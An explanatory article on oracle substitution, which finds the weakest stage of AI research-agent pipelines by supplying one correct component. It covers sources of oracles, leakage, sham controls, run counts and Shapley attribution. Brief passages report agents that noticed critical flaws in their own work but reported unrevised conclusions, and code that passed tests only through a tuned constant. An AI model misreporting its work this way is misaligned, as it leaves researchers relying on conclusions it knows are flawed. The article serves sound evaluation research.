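# Oracle substitution: finding the bottleneck in an AI research pipeline by supplying one correct component

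## What it means to replace one stage with a correct answer

Oracle substitution is a method for finding which step of a multi-step system limits its final result. An experimenter replaces one step's output with a correct answer, reruns the later steps, and measures how much the final result improves. If the improvement is large, that step may be worth working on. Engineers use the method on systems that chain several machine-learning components, and it also suits AI agents that do research, because they work in steps too.

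An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code editor and a shell. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and an order of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent gets with a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent (the model Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw) had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPU time and the open web to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

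It is hard to tell which step failed. The engineering seems to have been fine, as the agents debugged rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The opening ideas were not obviously at fault either, since the original authors found them reasonable and close to their own first approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up negative results. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that a few failed signals cannot show that no useful signal exists. The fault could lie in the test design, the decision to give up so early, or the final inference. The study's coauthors disagreed about the root cause, and their candidates included a lack of creativity, myopia and "epistemic lock-in".

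Kirgis and colleagues also reran one of the two questions with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and saw much the same failures. That makes it less likely that one badly built scaffold explains the result, but it doesn't show which stage failed. Oracle substitution would test that more directly. The agent would get the human authors' experimental design and do everything else itself, and the same reviewers would grade the new paper. The team did not try this. They wanted to see what agents can do alone, and the original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

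### Stages, oracles and gains

A pipeline is a task divided into steps whose outputs feed later steps, and each step is a stage. For empirical research in machine learning, six stages cover most of the work:

- Idea: the question or hypothesis that the project sets out to test.
- Plan: the design of the experiments, including datasets, baselines, controls and measures.
- Code: the program that carries out the plan.
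- Hyperparameters: the settings that someone has to fix before training starts, such as the learning rate.
- Selection of the result: the choice, among many trial runs, of the one to submit or report.
- Conclusion: the claims that the researcher draws from the results.

Other papers divide the work differently. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings, uses four stages: planning, implementation, execution and conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six: ideation, literature retrieval, execution, analysis, writing and the agent's review of its own report. Neither list has a separate stage for hyperparameters or for selecting a result, although these become separate jobs once an agent is tuning a model toward a score.

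End-to-end success is the share of full attempts that meet the final criterion, or the final score if the criterion is not pass/fail. An oracle is a source of correct output for one stage, such as a published answer, a human expert, a stronger model or a hidden score. The gain is end-to-end success with the oracle minus success without it. If an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks unaided and 35 when given a correct plan, the gain from the plan is 15 percentage points. The bottleneck is the stage whose correction gives the largest gain, and it can change with the model or the tasks.

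The oracle in a substitution experiment supplies the answer, whereas in software testing an "oracle" is the judge that compares what a program did with what it should have done and returns pass or fail. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audited one widely used agent benchmark and found a defect in its judge, which is an oracle in the testing sense. The same hidden score can serve as either kind of oracle. It grades the agent's chosen result when used at the end, and it replaces the selection stage when used earlier to pick the best of the agent's trial runs. A substitution experiment also needs a sound judge to measure the gain.

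### Deleting, scoring and replacing

A simple way to look for the weak stage is to read the logs of failed runs and count the errors, but the counts so far do not agree very well. Wang and colleagues, whose runs date mostly from August 2025, traced most wrong or missing claims to planning and conclusion. In *EXP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that runs from designing an experiment to drawing its conclusion, missing pieces of implementation had a prevalence of 39.71%, against 26.18% for missing conclusion content and 16.05% for incomplete or misclassified design variables. Fei and colleagues, with newer models, attributed only 7.9% of failures to weak engineering. The tasks, models and categories differ, so the disagreement may not mean much. The more basic problem is that counting errors does not show which ones made the agent fail. Fei and colleagues counted 12,712 failures in 800 runs, or about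 sixteen per run, and some of those may not have affected the outcome.

Ordinary ablation deletes a component and measures how far performance falls. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, his lecture slides for a Stanford course, Andrew Ng gives the example of a spam filter that reaches 99.9% with six clever features and 94% with none of them. He removes the features one after another, and removing the email text parser causes the largest drop, from 98.9% to 95%. Ablation therefore shows how much a component contributes in its present state, but not how much a better version would contribute. Suppose an agent has a planning step that writes useless plans. Deleting the step would not lower the success rate, so an experimenter might conclude that planning is unimportant, even though a good plan would have doubled the rate. Ablation also requires a system that still runs without the deleted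 component, and a research agent can run without a separate planning step but not without code.

Another approach is to score a stage alone by comparing its output with a reference. *EXP-Bench* scores design, implementation, execution and conclusion separately, and also scores whether the agent gets everything right. A stage score measures how well the stage does its own job, but not how much its errors affect the final result. An agent may lose marks for a plan that departs from the reference and still reach the right finding, or write a nearly perfect program whose one error ruins every later stage. Wang and colleagues make a related complaint that single-stage benchmarks do not test whether an agent can integrate several stages into one piece of research.

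Replacing the stage's output with a correct one shows how much the whole system would gain if this stage were right and the others stayed as they are, which is usually what someone deciding what to improve wants to know. According to Ng, ablation explains the gap between a poor baseline and current performance, while substitution, which he calls error analysis, explains the gap between current performance and perfection.

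### Ng's face-recognition pipeline

Ng's teaching example is a system that recognises people in photographs. One component removes the background, a face detector finds the face, and three more components mark out the eyes, nose and mouth. A classifier (logistic regression, a simple statistical model) then uses these features to identify the person. He calls the example artificial, so its numbers are illustrative, not measured. The system as built is right 85% of the time. Ng then supplies the true output for one component after another on the test images and records the accuracy each time. The last column below shows the change in accuracy from the row above.

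| Component that now has correct output | Accuracy | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (system as built) | 85% | |
| Background removal | 85.1% | 0.1 |
| Face detection, as well as the above | 91% | 5.9 |
| Eyes, as well as the above | 95% | 4 |
| Nose, as well as the above | 96% | 1 |
| Mouth, as well as the above | 97% | 1 |
| Logistic regression, as well as the above | 100% | 3 |

In Stanford University's lecture transcript *MachineLearning Lecture11*, Ng reads this table aloud. He tells the students that better face detection could add about 6 points, while even perfect background removal would add at most 0.1, so work on it is probably a waste of time. Without the table, a team could easily spend three months on background removal before finding that out. His slides conclude that face detection and eye segmentation have the most room for improvement. In *Ceiling analysis*, Ng uses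 the title phrase as the name of the procedure, which fits because each figure is meant as an upper limit on the gain from improving a component.

The substitutions in the table are cumulative. By the time Ng supplies the true position of the eyes, the background and the face are already correct, so the 4 points are what perfect eye segmentation adds to a system that already has perfect face detection. The table doesn't show what it would add to the system as built. Working cumulatively makes the rises sum to exactly the 15 points between the original system and 100%. (The last row has to be 100%, since the correct output of the final component is the answer.) But each rise depends on what came before it, and when a student asked about shuffling the order, Ng said there was no guarantee of a similar result. He also mentioned, in the context of ablation, the alternative of removing one component,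 measuring, putting it back, and going on to the next. Oracle substitution as defined above works that way, with one stage replaced and the rest left alone.

### Why research is a harder case

A person can mark the face in a photograph by hand, but nobody knows the right conclusion of a research project until someone has done the research, so the experimenter has to borrow correct answers from finished work. For example, one task that Wang and colleagues set is based on a study of racial bias in medical uses of language models. The human researchers first removed every racial indicator from the clinical notes, then added back a single race label and compared the model's predictions. All four agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two scored zero, and none scored above 34.2 out of 100. The published design could serve as an oracle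 for the plan stage, and supplying it would take only a couple of sentences.

Such material is scarce, however. Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers and ended with 100 tasks after dropping papers whose experiments were purely laboratory work or whose data were not public. Kirgis and colleagues avoided published answers altogether, so they had to find authors willing to spend days on grading, and they could study only two papers.

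A research question also has many acceptable answers, whereas the eyes in a photograph have one correct position. Seventy of the 100 tasks that Fei and colleagues built have no computable target, and a wide range of methods would be admissible for each. An oracle plan is then one good plan among several, and substituting it may replace a sound plan with one that is different but no better. It is unclear how often this would matter. Wang and colleagues checked the claims that their grader had marked wrong and found that only 4.5% to 10.9%, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives to the published finding. Most of the rest contradicted the finding or had nothing to do with the question. This is some evidence that the problem is small for conclusions on fairly constrained tasks with models from 2025, but weaker evidence about ideas and plans on open-ended tasks.

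Ng's photograph passes through the components once, from left to right, but a researcher with a bad result goes back and changes the plan or the idea. *EXP-Bench* does not capture this iteration, a gap noted in its limitations section. In one run by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and never revised its approach in the 110 hours that remained. A correct idea supplied at the start might also have been rejected after one hasty test on unsuitable data. To test the idea stage in such a system, an experimenter has to decide whether the oracle supplies an idea once or every time the agent returns for a new one. The two designs could give quite different gains.

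Some failures have no faulty output to replace. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues analysed, the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work, wrote it down, and then reported the unrevised conclusion. An AI judge assigned these labels. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but the team treats this group of failures as lower-confidence. A perfect review would probably change little, because the agent's own review had already identified the flaw and nothing required the agent to act on it. Fei and colleagues suggest a scaffold that blocks the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This changes how the stages connect without replacing the output of any stage.

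## How the correct answer is made, supplied and tested fairly

To replace a stage, an experimenter has to find a correct output for it, get the later stages to use that output, and compare the results with those of runs without it. A mistake in any of these steps changes the measured gain, and the error can't be detected from the final number alone.

### Where the correct answer comes from

For research tasks, the obvious oracle is a gold solution, a reference answer that people wrote or checked, such as the design in a published paper or a competition winner's report. These sources describe finished work that someone chose to publish, so they tend to omit failed attempts and details that seemed obvious. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor to check whether the reference answer is correct and complete, whether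 other valid answers exist, and whether the tests are too narrow.

Some gold solutions are wrong, and a wrong one can do more harm as an oracle than as an answer key, because the agent builds on it. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. One of them, OpenExempt, covers bankruptcy exemptions, which let a debtor keep some property up to set limits. In one task, the model calculates the most that each exemption can protect of each asset. In later tasks, it is given those amounts and must find the best overall allocation, which is in effect an oracle substitution for the earlier step.

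Xiao and Cai found that the supplied amounts conflicted with the benchmark's final answers in 33 of 100 records. For a car worth $8,200, the solved step gave $4,450 as the maximum that one exemption could protect, while the final reference answer used the same exemption to protect the whole car. The code that produced the solved steps applied each exemption once, even where the benchmark's annotations allowed two claims.

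They then tested how the faulty steps affected later answers, using 69 records. They specified some facts that the benchmark had left open, such as who owned what, and asked for the smallest value that must stay unprotected. Each model answered each case once with the released amounts, once with corrected amounts, and once with no amounts. The table gives the number of accepted answers out of 69.

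| Model | Released steps | Corrected steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Haiku 5.5 solved 19 fewer cases, a drop of about 28 percentage points, when given the released steps as the oracle. Before running the models, Xiao and Cai had identified 19 cases in which treating the released amounts as upper limits would change the answer, and 16 of Haiku's 19 rejected answers were in this group. All three models solved every case unaided, so the supplied steps could only lower their scores, and each figure rests on one response per case. The result is still fairly direct evidence that a bad oracle can produce a negative gain.

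Running the gold solution through the grader before the experiment is a sensible safeguard. For the mobile-phone tasks in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a coding agent with far more context than the tested agent proposed each reference solution. The team replayed it in a freshly reset container, and a human reviewer validated it. Replay confirms that a solution runs and passes, but it misses errors inherited from the code that produced the solution. When Xiao and Cai reran OpenExempt's valuation code, it reproduced the published amounts, including their errors. They calculated their own targets in two separate ways, and the results agreed on all 69 cases.

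Where no gold solution exists, a person can supply the answer during the run. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist supervised an AI agent that was writing cosmology software. The code used a tuned constant, 0.27, and passed every numerical test with errors below 1%, because the tests used the same cosmological parameters as the tuning. The physicist asked whether the constant appeared anywhere in CLASS-PT, an existing program in the same field. The agent answered correctly but had not raised the question.

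That one question was valuable, but it is hard to say which stage it replaced, since the agent learned from it both that something might be wrong and where to look. A live expert also reacts to each run, so the help differs between runs, and the expert learns the tasks along the way. Having the expert write the answers before any run starts avoids most of these problems, but then the answers can't be adapted to what the agent did.

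A stronger model is cheaper than an expert and can answer for every task, but its answers are often wrong. In one experiment in *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model gathered information for a weaker software-repair agent, including a test that reproduces the bug. Only 20.5% of the tests it wrote reproduced the issue fully, 55.5% missed some cases, and the rest either failed to reproduce it or came from runs in which the model could not get the software to run. Fewer than half of the lines it marked for editing were the right ones. This kind of oracle therefore measures the gain from a better stage rather than a correct one, though that may well be the more useful figure for someone planning real improvements.

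The typical fault in picking the best of the agent's trial runs by hidden test score is that it favors lucky runs. If an agent trains twenty equally good models, their test scores will still differ by chance, and the luckiest model will be picked. Part of the gain then comes from fitting the test set, and no legitimate selection rule could reproduce that part. Using one half of the hidden test to pick and the other half to grade removes it. A good score also doesn't show that a result is right for the right reason, as the constant 0.27 illustrates.

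### Getting the agent to use the answer

In a pipeline with fixed stages, the experimenter can overwrite the output of one stage so that the next stage receives only the correct version, as in Ng's face-recognition example. Many research agents have no separate stages to overwrite, because one model plans, codes and revises in a single loop. The experimenter can then add the answer to the prompt or to the files the agent works on. Li and colleagues appended the oracle information to the first prompt and also installed the correct tests in the repository so that the agent could run them.

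Overwriting gives the most control, while an answer placed in the prompt or the workspace is closer to advice, which the agent can ignore. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable instructions for agents, distinguishes whether supplied material is visible to the agent, whether the agent loads it, whether the agent follows it, and whether the outcome improves. A run can fail at any of these steps. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), for example, agents saw only the names and descriptions of skills (files of reusable instructions) and chose which ones to open, so a skill could be in the workspace but never read.

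An agent given a plan may not follow it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a software-repair agent using four models. The agent's prompt normally includes a plan to explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction step on easier problems. When the researchers changed the plan to put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first.

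Liu and colleagues suspect that habits from training compete with the written plan, and that the plan loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up in the context. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, which fits the second explanation. These were 2025 models following a general workflow, so newer agents may comply better with a correct plan for a specific task. But the pattern seems to extend beyond plans. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) covers the instruction files that developers leave for coding agents. Agents followed the measurable instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

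An agent may also use a supplied answer but misread it. In the OpenExempt experiment, Gemma missed five cases when it had the corrected amounts and none when it had no amounts. Each amount was the most that one exemption could protect if nothing else had drawn on the same allowance, so the amounts could not all apply at once. Xiao and Cai don't establish that Gemma treated them as if they could, but that is an easy mistake to make with a list of maxima. A supplied answer probably needs a sentence explaining what it means and assumes.

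Li and colleagues instructed the agent to fully trust the supplied information, partly to reduce random variation between runs. This should limit second-guessing, but it also makes a wrong answer key more dangerous, so the instruction is safe only if the key has been carefully audited.

An experimenter can check use by logging whether the agent opened the file, and then by comparing its actions with the answer. Liu and colleagues did the comparison automatically. Their program labels each action with a phase of the plan and computes three scores:

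- Coverage: the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order: the share of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the right sequence.
- Fidelity: the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together, which falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An agent that explores and patches but never reproduces or validates gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or about 0.63 overall. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and agreement was nearly perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement). The equivalent check for a research plan is whether the datasets, controls and comparisons it names appear in the code that ran. In Wang and colleagues' racial-bias task, one would check that the agent's program removes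 the existing racial indicators before it adds a label.

Dropping the runs in which the agent ignored the oracle would bias the result. In the earlier example, the agent solves 20 of 100 tasks unaided and 35 with correct plans, a gain of 15 points. Suppose it follows 60 of the plans and solves 30 of those tasks, and ignores the other 40 and solves 5. Counting only the followed plans would give a success rate of 50% and an apparent gain of 30 points. But the agent chose which plans to follow, and it may have followed them on the easier tasks. Zhang makes the same point about skills, since the agent itself chooses which runs use one. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* handles this by counting runs in which the agent read no skill as ordinary attempts. An experimenter can report the share of runs that followed the oracle next to the gain, which helps to explain a small gain.

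### Leakage

Leakage is information about later stages that an oracle for one stage carries with it. A published idea leaks the fact that it worked, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one in five of an agent's own ideas is workable, and the agent can carry out a workable idea half the time. Its success rate is 10%. Supplying a published idea raises the rate to 50%, partly because it removes the search through bad ideas. A human expert whose ideas are workable one time in three would raise the rate only to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between using a good source of ideas and using an idea known to work is likely to be large in most research.

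A supplied component can also leak information more directly. A gold test shows the agent exactly what the grader will check, so the agent no longer has to work out what the task requires. A plan from a finished paper may include the prediction that the effect should shrink on the larger dataset, which gives away the conclusion. A snippet of code may contain the name of the one function that solves the problem.

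Masking means deleting from the supplied answer anything the replaced stage could not have known, such as results, effect sizes or the direction of the finding. A workable test is whether a competent person doing only this stage could have written a given sentence. Li and colleagues masked and reworded their oracle tests by hiding the test code that appeared in error traces and replacing test bodies with plain-language requirements.

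Paraphrasing the supplied component tests whether the gain depends on its exact wording, since a name or phrase copied from the reference may give away the answer. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) does this carefully. The study produced four rewritten versions of each of 88 skill documents, ranging from general principles to step-by-step checklists. Every version had to follow a ledger of allowed content, so that added or dropped facts would be noticed. These controls reduced changes in content but could not rule out differences in meaning, length or emphasis, so a small change in the gain after paraphrasing is not strong evidence.

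With graded hints, the experimenter supplies the answer in increasing detail, perhaps a one-line direction, then a paragraph on the method, then the full design, and measures success at each level. RExBench, a benchmark in which agents extend existing research code, uses graded hints. If most of the gain appears only when the hint includes file names or expected values, leakage is a likely reason. If the one-line direction gives most of the gain, the agent mainly lacked a direction.

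None of this corrects for published ideas being known to work. A better control would be ideas that competent people wrote down before anyone knew the outcome, including ones that later failed. Research proposals and preregistered studies might supply them, although collecting enough would take a lot of effort.

Information can also leak into the condition without the oracle. If the model was trained on the paper, it may be able to reproduce part of the answer unaided, which makes the oracle's measured benefit too small. Liu and colleagues found that some agents failed to fix certain bugs when given a plan but fixed them without one. They flagged training-data contamination as a possible reason and repeated the study on a less contaminated benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem by using papers that were not yet public.

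### Keeping the two arms comparable

A supplied plan saves the agent work. Suppose an agent has 120 steps and normally spends 50 of them on planning. If it receives the plan under the same limit, it has 50 extra steps for coding and debugging, and any gain reflects both the quality of the plan and the extra steps. To isolate the plan's quality, the experimenter has to give both arms the same 70 steps for the remaining work. Li and colleagues divided the budget this way in their two-model experiment. The stronger model had 50 steps to gather information and the weaker one had 70 to fix the bug, which matched the 120 steps of an agent working alone.

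Keeping the limit at 120 makes sense if the question is what the plan is worth in total, including the time it saves. Zhang says a component's total effect and its effect under a fixed budget answer different questions. The budget rule has to be set in advance because the treatment affects how much of the budget a run uses. The choice of budget can change the result. In a web-agent study by Hajimiri and colleagues, which Zhang reviews, the gains from a more elaborate agent could disappear when the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed view of each page.

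Any extra text in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour, whatever its content. Liu and colleagues found that adding one harmless instruction, to summarise the changes before submitting, led the model DeepSeek-R1 to produce pervasive tool-call errors in 413 runs. If that instruction had been part of an oracle, the errors would have been blamed on the oracle's content. The remedy is a sham hint, which matches the oracle's length and format but does not contain the answer. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* includes a control of this type. In its experiments, translating an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into Chinese cut the rate at which runs broke down from 9.81% to 1.76%. The Chinese text was shorter, so another test added redundant text to restore the original length. The rate was then 1.30%, so the shorter length is unlikely to explain the drop.

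A plan for a different task could mislead the agent if used as the sham text. Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan hurt more than no plan. A misleading sham would lower the comparison arm's score and inflate the gain. A longer restatement of the task description is probably safer.

The scoring needs checking too, especially when the experimenter has put reference material into the agent's environment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* audits τ-bench, a benchmark that grades a run by replaying the reference solution in a database and comparing the end states, but does not restore the database afterwards. The benchmark's own scoring program was unaffected, but the study's program read the database again after the session, when it held the state left by the reference solution. The study's program recorded 4,194 of 4,320 runs as passing the database check. When the runs were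 replayed against a clean database, 2,883 passed, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The fall ranged from 24 to 34 points across four agents, so the error also distorted the comparison between them.

A judge can also be too strict. In the LegalBench tax task that Xiao and Cai audited, the scorer deleted decimal points before reading the amount. It accepted 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of three models, and 87 to 91 after they corrected it. Even a perfect oracle would have shown little gain under the old scorer. A few runs whose correct score is known in advance catch most such faults. A run that does nothing has to fail, and both the reference solution and a correct answer written in another accepted form have to pass.

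The two arms should be compared on their mean score over runs. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that one software-repair system solved 54.0% of tasks on average and 70.0% in at least one of five runs. MLRC-Bench, a benchmark built on machine-learning research competitions, scores an agent by its best run out of eight. Taking the best of several runs raises the scores of both arms, but not equally, because it rewards variability. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on each run has a mean of 50% and a best-of-five score of 97%. If a supplied plan makes it always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the others, its mean rises by 10 points, but its best-of-five score falls by 37.

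Running both arms on the same tasks and taking the difference in score on each task keeps variation in task difficulty out of the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these paired differences and gives formulas for their standard errors. A single run per arm is still unreliable. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task in both arms, one run per arm will show a gain on about a quarter of the tasks and a loss on another quarter, even though the oracle has no effect. Zhang warns against treating the frequency of such flips as the share of tasks that the treatment helps or harms.

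Holding the model's random choices fixed doesn't solve this either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran software-repair agents 60,000 times, including at temperature 0, which should remove randomness. Scores from single runs of the whole benchmark still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. A null test is a useful precaution. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) performs one on two samples of the same model. The equivalent here is to compare two sets of runs without the oracle, where any "gain" found would be an error in the analysis.

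### How many runs are enough

Research agents often start from low success rates, so a typical question is whether an oracle raises success from 10% to 20%. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also uses, gives the number of independent runs in each arm:

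n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)²

The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. The middle bracket is the variance of a pass/fail outcome at 10% plus the variance at 20%. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per arm and 400 in total. The same formula gives these approximate numbers for other rises.

| True rise in success | Runs per arm |
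|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 20% to 35% | 140 |
| 10% to 30% | 60 |
| 10% to 40% | 30 |

Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 takes more than three times as many runs. With 100 tasks in each arm, an experiment would detect a true rise from 20% to 35% only about two times in three.

Pairing by task can reduce these numbers. In the best case, the oracle turns one task in ten from a certain failure into a certain success and changes nothing else. About 80 tasks with one run per arm are then enough to detect the rise from 10% to 20%. If chance decides most outcomes within a task, pairing barely helps and the number stays at about 200.

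The calculation assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on the same task are not independent. An experimenter with twelve tasks could reach 204 runs per arm by running each task 17 times. Suppose again that the oracle rescues one task in ten. A sample of twelve tasks then has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of containing no such task, in which case the measured gain would be about zero however many times the agent ran. In samples with two or three such tasks, the measured gain would be far too large. Repeated runs improve the estimate for these twelve tasks but provide very little information about other tasks.

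Repeating a task is more informative when its outcome varies between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. For half of the points, the four extra runs only confirmed the first result. For the other half they added information, so a few repeats per task are worthwhile once the experimenter has run out of new tasks.

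A single unusual task can also dominate a small set. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Treating every run as independent hides that task's influence and makes the reported error too small. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* avoids this by giving each task equal weight and estimating uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of whole tasks with all their runs. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, estimates that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

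Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run is one pass over all 500 tasks of the benchmark, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts per agent. These recommended run counts account only for the noise between runs on those same 500 tasks.

Few research benchmarks are that large, and their runs are expensive. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model credits for each project, and 400 runs that each used that full amount would cost $1.2 million. An experimenter who can afford 30 tasks per arm can expect to detect a rise from 10% to 40%, but would usually miss a rise from 10% to 20%.

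## What the size of the gain says about the stages

The gain from an oracle depends on how often the replaced stage fails and how often the other stages would have succeeded. The arithmetic is simplest for a pipeline in series, where every stage has to succeed, if the stages succeed or fail independently.

### Stages in series

Let p_i be the probability that stage i succeeds and P the end-to-end success rate. If the stages are independent and run in series, P is the product of all the p_i. An oracle for stage i raises p_i to 1, so the success rate becomes P / p_i and the gain is P / p_i − P.

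Suppose an agent finds a workable idea 40% of the time, plans soundly 80% of the time, writes correct code 50% of the time and selects the right result 70% of the time. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.112, or about 11%.

| Stage | Own success rate | End-to-end success if perfect | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 0.4 | 0.28 | 16.8 |
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| Code | 0.5 | 0.224 | 11.2 |
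| Selection | 0.7 | 0.16 | 4.8 |

In a series of independent stages, replacing the weakest stage with a perfect one always gives the largest gain. Reliability engineers have long used the same calculation for machines. In the lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand calls the gain from a perfect component its "improvement potential". Vatn (2021), in *TPK4120*, gets the same ranking from a related measure, the change in the system's reliability when one component's reliability changes slightly.

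The gain in points also depends on the other stages. If the same agent wrote correct code only 10% of the time, its baseline would be 2.24%, and a perfect idea would raise it to 5.6%. The gain from the idea would fall from 16.8 points to 3.4, although the idea stage has not changed. The ratio of the two success rates is 2.5 in both cases. Points are better for deciding what to repair in one system, while ratios are better for comparing the idea stages of two systems. The inverse of the ratio also gives an estimate of the stage's own success rate (0.112 / 0.28 = 0.4), which is useful for stages that are hard to grade directly.

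Some scaffolds have components that are not in series. If two agents write the code separately and one correct program is enough, the code stage fails only when both agents fail. With success rates of 50% and 30%, the stage succeeds 65% of the time. Rausand shows that in such a parallel system a perfect version of either component gives the same gain, because the system can then no longer fail. A small improvement helps more when it is made to the stronger component. Ten more points for the better coder raise the stage to 72%, and ten more for the weaker one raise it to 70%. So the product formula should be used only after checking how the stages connect.

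### When stages fail together

Rausand warns that these formulas do not hold when components depend on each other, for example when one cause can make several fail. For research agents, the obvious common cause is task difficulty. Suppose a pipeline has two stages, idea and code, and half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Each stage succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, or 50% overall, so the product formula predicts 25% end-to-end success and a gain of 25 points from a perfect idea. The true baseline is 41%, because the two stages tend to succeed on the same tasks. A perfect idea raises it to 50%, a gain of only 9 points.

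The gain is the success rate with the oracle minus the success rate without it. Measuring it doesn't require the stages to be independent, because the experimenter measures both rates on complete runs. That is the main reason to rerun the pipeline instead of multiplying stage scores. The gain can be negative, as with the faulty OpenExempt steps. If the stages aren't independent, the ratio of the two rates is still meaningful, but it measures something narrower. In the example, 0.41 / 0.50 = 82%, which is how often the idea stage succeeds in runs where the code stage succeeds. Many of the idea stage's other failures happen on tasks that the agent would fail anyway.

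### Faults that hide each other

A run with an unworkable idea and a bug in its code fails for two reasons, and correcting one of them doesn't rescue it. An experimenter who tests one oracle at a time could then find that neither stage matters much. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Oracle supplied | End-to-end success |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Correct idea | 12% |
| Correct code | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

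The separate gains are 2 and 10 points, and the joint gain is 50. The interaction is the difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = (60 − 10) − (12 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 38 points

If each run had a fixed set of faults and an oracle never did harm, the simplest reading would be that out of 100 runs, 10 succeed unaided, 2 need only a better idea, 10 need only better code, 38 need both, and 40 fail for other reasons. Strictly, the interaction is the number of runs that need both oracles minus the number that either alone would rescue, so it can be negative. Working code for a published method more or less reveals the idea, so supplying the idea as well may add nothing, and summing the two separate gains would count the same rescued runs twice.

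Some interaction is normal even when stages are independent. In the four-stage example, a perfect idea and perfect code together raise success from 11.2% to 56%. That is a gain of 44.8 points, while the separate gains sum to 28. The interaction is the remaining 16.8 points, and it comes entirely from multiplying the stages' success rates. Comparing ratios is a better test of whether faults cluster in the same runs. In the table, a correct idea multiplies the baseline of 10% by 1.2 and correct code multiplies it by 2, so independent stages would reach 24% with both oracles. The actual figure is 60%, so the two faults tend to occur together in that example.

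It is unclear how large such interactions are in real research agents. Li and colleagues found that in software repair, the gain from combining oracles did not equal the sum of their separate gains, but I know of no comparable measurement for the idea and code stages of a research project.

### Dividing the gain between the stages

When gains interact, there is no single natural way to divide the credit for a joint gain. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides it by averaging each stage's added gain over every order of correcting the stages. In the example, correcting the idea adds 2 points if done first and 40 if done after the code (60 − 20), so its Shapley value is 21. Correcting the code adds 10 points if done first and 48 if done second, so its value is 29. The two values sum to the joint gain of 50. Each value is the stage's separate gain plus half of the interaction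 (2 + 19 for the idea and 10 + 19 for the code).

With more stages, the formula averages a stage's gain over every set S of other stages that the experimenter might already have corrected:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of stages, v(S) is end-to-end success when every stage in S is corrected, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the stages in S come before stage i.

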